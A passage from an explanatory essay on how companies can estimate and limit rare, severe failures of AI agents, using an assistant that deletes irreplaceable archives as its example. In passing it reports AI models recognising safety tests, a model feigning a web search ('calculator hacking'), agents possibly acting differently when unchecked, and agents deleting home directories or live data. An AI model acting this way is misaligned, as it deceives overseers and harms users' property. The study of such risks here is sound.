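*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the condition to the rewards the algorithm receives instead of their expected values. At a baseline of $20, one lost archive would then use up the savings from 250,000 approval users. A company with enough savings could still incur that loss without breaking the rule. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies its condition in every round, so earlier good results can't offset a later poor choice. But the condition concerns the expected reward of each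 choice, and a choice with a good expected reward can still destroy an archive.

Returning to the existing version, or baseline, may not undo the damage either. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies systems whose actions change the situation they face next. It warns that exploration can lead to states where even the baseline performs badly for a while. For example, if an assistant overwrites an archive without asking, making it ask for approval again does not restore the archive.

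*Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) applies a similar idea to ordinary product releases. It proposes automatically expanding the treatment group towards half of all users, as fast as a limit on the risk of a large loss allows. If the assistant's company estimated that risk only from early stages without a severe failure, the release would appear to make money and would speed up. If the company instead assumed from the start that one user in 100,000 would lose $500,000, the expected net cost would be $3 per treated user. A limit of $1 million on the expected cost would then stop the release at about 333,000 treated users, well short of 5 million, half its users.

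### How many trials does it take to learn about a rare event?

All of these algorithms learn about severe failures by observing them. If a version fails for a share p of its users, the first failure comes after 1/p users on average. For the assistant, that means 100,000 users of the autonomous version. A better method of choosing between the versions can't reduce this number, because users of the approval version don't experience this kind of failure.

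In *Best arm identification in rare events*, Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023) study the corresponding problem for rare gains. Their main example is advertising, where perhaps one person in a thousand clicks on an ad and few of those who click buy anything. They ask how many trials an algorithm needs to identify the best ad with a chosen level of confidence.

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to one over the rate of the rare event. If all purchases become ten times rarer and ten times larger, the average value of each ad stays the same, but the algorithm needs about ten times as many trials. The algorithm that Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose reduces computing time by a factor of 6 to 12, but it needs 1% to 13% more trials than the method they compare it with, so it doesn't avoid this problem.

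An advertiser can wait for rare purchases at little cost, because an unsuccessful ad wastes only the price of showing it. To learn the failure rate the same way, the assistant's company would have to let users lose archives.

### Bringing in knowledge from outside

Liaw and Plaut describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an algorithm has two untried actions, one leading to an unlimited reward and the other to an unlimited loss. Without further information, it can only guess which is which. Any guarantee against disaster therefore requires an assumption about what the algorithm knows before it acts.

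The simplest way to keep a bandit algorithm from causing a rare catastrophe is to impose a safety constraint that the company already knows. For instance, the company can forbid permanent deletion without approval and let the algorithm choose among the remaining designs. The algorithm doesn't have to learn that overwriting an archive is harmful, but people have to identify the dangerous actions beforehand.

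Some algorithms learn the constraint, starting from an action known to be safe. Liaw and Plaut note that these methods generally assume a limit on the harm each step can do and a known safety margin for the starting action. Those assumptions let the algorithm take some risks and make up for them later, which doesn't work when the harm is the loss of an irreplaceable file.

Another source of knowledge is a person. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. If μ_t is the chance that its action in round t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened before, then

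chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds minus the agent's. An ordinary bandit algorithm succeeds if its average regret per round approaches zero, even if it keeps making serious mistakes. Here, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must approach zero as T grows.

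The agent never observes the chance of catastrophe, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

with L a constant. In words, an action the mentor chose in a similar situation should be almost as safe here as the mentor's own choice.

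This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the others, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough rounds a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

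A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor follows a rule from a known set that isn't too complex by standard measures from learning theory. For one of those measures, the situations must also be spread out enough. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes by learning which rules agree with the mentor, partly from questions it asks at random. To limit the danger of each mistake, it also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering.

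If n numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on regret after T rounds shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the upper bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, after a million rounds these factors are 0.01 and 10% for n = 1, and about 0.52 and 72% for n = 10. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for complicated work, though an agent may do better in practice than its worst case.

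Whether the file-editing assistant avoids a catastrophe depends on which situations it treats as similar. A signed contract called "draft" may look almost identical to 299 worthless drafts. If the assistant's description of a file omits the signature, or whether another copy exists, the assistant will treat the contract as familiar and delete it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem with spots on X-rays. If the risk jumps once a spot exceeds 3 millimetres, a good description should distinguish sharply between 3 and 3.1 millimetres. The paper's algorithm doesn't need the full description, but it needs a reliable way to tell when a situation is unfamiliar.

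The mentor matters just as much, because the theory guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor as careless as Anthropic's paid testers, who approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, would give little protection. Asking people less often might make them more attentive, but the model treats the mentor's behaviour as fixed.

The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to doing useful work, which the 2024 paper had left as an open question. Its agent acts in a world where some actions have permanent effects and nothing is reset after a mistake. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while it asks the mentor questions less and less often.

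A mentor isn't always available, so Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that can only act or do nothing. Doing nothing earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can safely learn which ones would reward action.

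Their algorithm sets a boundary around familiar situations and does nothing outside it. Inside the boundary, it acts in each kind of situation until the evidence shows that kind is harmful. For any fixed distribution of situations, its average regret per round approaches zero, but slowly when many numbers describe each situation.

The algorithm can still make mistakes inside the boundary, and their size is limited only if rewards change gradually. A folder of worthless drafts and a folder that also contains the only signed contract may differ by a single file, yet deleting the first saves half a minute and deleting the second could cost $500,000. The constant that limits how fast rewards change would have to be enormous to allow such a jump, and the limit on regret grows in proportion to that constant.

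## What other evidence can reveal rare, severe failures?

The tests described so far reveal a severe failure only after it has happened to somebody. A company can also look for failures without waiting for someone to be harmed, by running the new version on copies of old work or by studying mistakes that didn't lead to a loss. It can then limit the damage from the failures it misses.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

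In June 2026, OpenAI published a method it calls deployment simulation. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, removes the model's last reply from each and has the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader flags misbehavior in the new replies, and the share of replies flagged is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

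Conventional safety tests use prompts chosen to provoke failures, so they reveal little about how often failures happen in normal use. Models can also recognize these tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified nearly all conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested the method on successive GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies,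 about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

A forecast that takes much less work is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most needs to foresee these large changes, but it can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

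In its post, though not in the paper, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. That figure is consistent with the samples of roughly 200,000 conversations from each earlier model, in which such behaviour would occur about once. Williams and colleagues calculate a weaker limit for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour, about 1 in 35,000 even with 700,000 conversations, because they count on their audit to notice a new behaviour only if it occurs at least ten times.

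At 20 actions per user, the figure used earlier, the assistant causes one severe failure per 2 million actions. A simulation of 200,000 actions would contain 0.1 severe failures on average, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires simulating about 6 million actions. That takes a lot of computing, but no real user loses an archive when a simulated action fails.

The company could simulate far fewer actions if it knew which kinds were likely to fail severely. Suppose all severe failures occur in the 1% of actions that touch old or unusual files. Simulating only those actions would cut the requirement to 60,000, and the company could multiply the resulting failure rate by 1% to get the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of weighted sampling as future work. The method misses any failure in the other 99%.

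The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, but old conversations can't show what users will ask for once an assistant can do something new. The main study left out conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex, so its error rates are weak evidence about an assistant that edits files.

### Can a simulation reproduce an agent's tools?

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the harm the company is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. They gave this model the results from the original run, the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

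This method was tried on about 120,000 runs of coding agents by OpenAI employees. For each run, another model was given a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the stand-in had no extra information and 49.5% of the time when the stand-in had all the extra information, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A convincing simulation can still get the consequences of an action wrong. If it has no record that a "draft" is the only signed copy of a contract, it will report a successful deletion, and the grader will miss the mistake. For file editing, the company could avoid this by copying the whole folder and running the new version on the copy, but somebody would still need to recognize which deleted files mattered.

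The company can also learn something from the old version's logs. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study changes to the checks on an agent's actions by replaying each logged run up to the first point where the old and new rules would differ. If the rules never differ, the log already contains the outcome. If the new rule would stop the run, the log is enough as long as it records whether any harm occurred before that point. But if the agent would continue along a path it didn't take in the logged run, the log can't show what would happen next.

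Removing approval creates runs of that last kind. If the user approved the assistant's list unchanged, both versions would have deleted the same files. But if the user took a file off the list, the autonomous version would have deleted that file, so the company has to rerun the job from that point, which requires a copy of the folder saved when the assistant asked for approval. The comparison also assumes that the assistant draws up the same list when it knows nobody will check it.

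In an isolated command-line environment, Zhao and colleagues tested two checks that refused risky commands and let the agent try something else. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether either check was acceptable. Rerunning only the blocked runs from saved states produced the same decisions as a live test and took half as many calls to the agent.

### Forecasting the worst queries

A test of 1,000 queries may produce no failures even if some queries come close to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near failures to predict failures across many more queries.

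They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way to estimate this is to repeat the query many times and count how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, a faster way is to read off the probability the model assigns to that sentence.

Queries with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk, so the next step is to forecast how high those probabilities go in a larger set. Each probability p becomes a score,

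ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the share S of queries with a score above ψ often follows a straight line for high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n will exceed,

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

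and reversing the first formula turns it back into a probability.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is 10⁻² for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹, or one answer in ten, for the most dangerous in 100,000. A developer could make this forecast after 1,000 queries without having observed any failures.

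Small errors in the starting figures can produce large errors in the forecast, though. If the figure for 1,000 queries were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 10.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some missed badly. 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

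They also forecast how often different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

These deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and both used queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue beyond that size, but they haven't checked it on the billions of queries that a popular service receives.

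### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Asking the same question thousands of times is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a second version that misbehaves often, collect its answers and correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

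Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the original and altered models. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, the original model's risk of giving a harmful answer is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain repetition. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the risk. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the risk of a harmful answer from the model Llama-3.1-8B at about 1 in 8 million, but at 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

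The method needs access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from models that don't reason before replying, so it remains unproven for agents that take dozens of steps.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare events using only a model's answers. The method sends the model 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe results, generates similar prompts whose results are at least as severe, and repeats. Each stage reaches a level of severity about a tenth as likely as the one before.

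For example, they estimated how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would answer a random prompt with at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of words). The thresholds rose in stages from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated a rate of about 1 in 3,000. Without the stages, that many prompts would have produced about one such answer.

Eshra and colleagues used another model to help draw the strings of tokens that serve as prompts, and changing that model shifted some estimates by up to a hundredfold. They say their results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, and that they haven't validated the method for much rarer events.

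*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models to make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues more accurate. This could help a company decide whether to launch, but it doesn't necessarily make failures less frequent.

### When extrapolation fails

These methods work when rare failures are more extreme versions of common behaviour. Answer length is a good example, because an answer of 20,000 tokens is a longer version of one of 8,000. File losses may have no milder version, as with the coding agent that wiped a home directory because a file was named "~". If none of the 1,000 folders in a test contains a file with that name, the ten highest scores come from unrelated mistakes, and the line through them predicts more of those mistakes.

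Importance sampling finds unlikely answers to a given query, so it can miss failures that are rare because the situation is rare, rather than because the model's behaviour varies. Suppose the assistant overwrites an archive every time it meets a certain folder layout, but only one user in 100,000 has that layout. Repeating other users' jobs won't reveal the failure, so the company has to find a folder with that layout.

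Even for failures of the right kind, a risk of 1 in 2 million actions is about 200 times smaller than the 1-in-10,000 risk that Angell and colleagues estimated from 500 samples.

### Counting precursors instead of losses

A precursor is an event that is much more common than a severe failure and sometimes leads to one. For the assistant, one possible precursor is permanently deleting a file that has no other copy. Most of these files are worthless, but they include every contract the assistant loses.

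Suppose these deletions are 1,000 times as common as destroyed archives, so they affect one treated user in 100 over two weeks. The table compares how many users are needed for 80% power.

| Difference to detect | Counting destroyed archives | Counting deletions of last copies |
|---|---|---|
| None in the control arm, the stated rate in the treatment arm | 790,000 per arm | 790 per arm |
| A doubling from the stated rate | 2.35 million per arm | 2,300 per arm |

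With 50,000 treated users, the company would expect 500 users with a precursor instead of half a destroyed archive.

A significant difference in the precursor doesn't settle the launch, however. If the company counts unapproved deletions, the control arm has none by design, and the test will show only that the feature is switched on. To work out the harm, the company needs the conversion rate c, the share of precursors that end in a severe loss:

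expected loss per user = 0.01 × c × $500,000

If c is one in 1,000, this is the same $5 as before. If c is one in 10,000, it is 50 cents, and the new version is better. The two versions break even at one in 2,500. The company can't measure c by counting losses among the 500 precursors, because at one in 1,000 it would expect only half a loss. If it kept copies of the deleted files, it could instead look at them and ask their owners what each one was worth.

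The precursor is a surrogate, so using it brings back the assumption that its relation to severe failures stays the same. Suppose an update trains the assistant to leave temporary files alone, which halves the number of last copies it deletes. If each remaining deletion of a last copy is three times as likely as before to destroy something irreplaceable, severe failures rise by 50% while the precursor falls by 50%. A team rewarded for reducing the precursor could cause this unintentionally.

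Near misses are another kind of precursor, and the assistant's company already has records of some. In the worked example, the 10 million users of the approval version remove about 100 irreplaceable archives from the assistant's lists every two weeks. The autonomous version would have caused a disaster in each case, so the records provide strong evidence against the launch before any test begins.

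Finding that evidence takes work because most of the files users remove from lists will be trivial. If users remove a million files every two weeks, a filter that keeps the most suspicious 1% leaves 10,000, which people could check in about 830 hours at five minutes each. The count would still be too low, because users who approve lists without reading them leave no near misses. But analysing agents' work on a large scale is feasible. Anthropic has examined millions of interactions with its agents, partly to see whether their actions were risky.

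### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose it releases the autonomous assistant to 1% of its 10 million users for two weeks, then to 10%, then to half, and then to everyone. On average, one severe failure occurs in the first stage and ten in the second. If victims complain at once and the company stops at the first lost archive, it will almost certainly stop by the end of the second stage.

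Slow discovery undermines a staged rollout. If losses take an average of 26 weeks to be discovered, as assumed earlier, the assistant will have destroyed an average of 11 archives by the end of the second stage, but there is a 62% chance that nobody will have noticed any of the losses. In that case, the company would expand to 5 million users. The stages have to last about as long as it takes to discover the harm, and a company can't know how long that is for a kind of failure it has never seen.

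If the new version turned out to be safe, the three two-week stages before the full launch would also have cost users about $48 million in missed gains. One-day stages would reduce that to $3.4 million, but if the version were unsafe, the first two would together produce an average of only 0.8 severe failures. Delaying a font change this way would be a waste, but when the change gives permission to delete files, whether longer stages are better depends on how likely the company thinks a severe failure is and how quickly it would find out.

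### Learning from a single incident

One destroyed archive isn't statistically significant, but it can explain how the failure happens. Suppose the company investigates and finds that the assistant confuses two folders when one is a shortcut to the other. The failure rate from this cause is then

share of users with such folders × chance of failure when the assistant meets them

Both parts are much easier to measure than their product. The company could search its records and find about 333 users out of 10 million who gave the assistant such a folder in the last two weeks, or one in 30,000. It could then rerun the job 1,000 times on a copy. If the assistant destroys the archive in 300 runs, the overall failure rate is 30% of one in 30,000, or one in 100,000. Provided the search finds every such folder and the reruns are typical, this estimate is accurate to within about 15%, even though the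 company has seen only one real loss.

The result covers only this cause, so it is a lower limit on the total. An investigation also can't protect the first victim, because it starts after the harm. *AGENT-RISK* mentions a company that separated its development databases from live ones only after a coding agent had deleted live data.

Stopping a launch after any incident can be too strict. An assistant that destroys one archive per million users is worth $1.50 more per user than the version that asks. With 10 million users, it destroys ten archives every two weeks but produces a net gain of $15 million, which the company would forgo if it had to withdraw the assistant after the first loss. Investigating is more useful than banning the feature automatically because the company may be able to fix the cause and keep the feature.

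### Letting experts block a launch

Experts can object to a design before anyone has used it. They can know without seeing a failure that an assistant with permission to overwrite files may overwrite the wrong one, so in principle a veto can prevent a disaster however rare it is. OpenAI promised to take such judgments more seriously after its testers' doubts about GPT-4o proved right. But experts can only object to problems they think of or notice, and they may be wrong.

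Suppose a company considers 100 new permissions. Ten are dangerous and would each lose $3 per user, while the other 90 would each gain $2. Its experts veto 70% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. They block seven dangerous permissions, which saves $21 per user, and nine safe ones, which forgoes $18. If only five of the 100 were dangerous, the same veto rates would save $10.50 per user and forgo $19. A veto is therefore most useful for the kinds of permission that are often dangerous. Experts can also ask for a safer design, which can be better than simply refusing.

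### Limiting what an action can destroy

The company may not need to know the failure rate precisely if it can limit the size of each loss. It could keep backups, let users undo deletions, or stop the assistant from spending more than a fixed amount. These measures reduce the harm itself, whereas capping losses in the analysis changes only the data.

Suppose backups ensure that no failure costs a user more than $1,000. One treated user in 100,000 still suffers a failure, but the expected loss falls from $5 to one cent per user. The true effect of acting without approval becomes

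$2 − $0.01 = +$1.99 per user.

The table shows this for several limits. The last column, calculated with the rule of three, gives the largest expected loss compatible with a test in which none of the 50,000 treated users has a failure.

| Largest possible loss | True effect per user | Upper limit on expected loss after a test without failures |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | −$3.00 | $30 |
| $100,000 | +$1.00 | $6 |
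| $10,000 | +$1.90 | 60 cents |
| $1,000 | +$1.99 | 6 cents |

Limiting each loss to $1,000 makes the ordinary A/B test informative again. One user in 500 would have to suffer a loss of that size to cancel the $2 gain, compared with one in 250,000 without the limit. At a rate of one in 500, the treatment arm would contain about 100 failures, so any failure rate high enough to make the launch a mistake would be obvious in the test.

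Limits cost money, because backups take storage and a spending cap blocks some legitimate purchases. In this example, the autonomous version is still better if the limit costs less than $1.99 per user every two weeks.

An undo option also has to last long enough for owners to notice the loss. If they take 26 weeks on average to discover a lost file, a 30-day recycle bin saves only about 15% of the archives, and the true effect is still about −$2.24. Keeping deleted files for a year would save 86% and raise the effect to about +$1.30. The assistant must not be able to empty the bin or delete the backups. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, cannot be undone.

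A limit on each loss doesn't limit the total. A $1,000 cap on each purchase allows $500,000 of damage in 500 purchases, so the cap should apply to everything the assistant spends for one user over a set period. A faulty update could also affect every user at once. If all 10 million users lost $1,000 each, the total would be $10 billion. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would limit the loss to $100 million.
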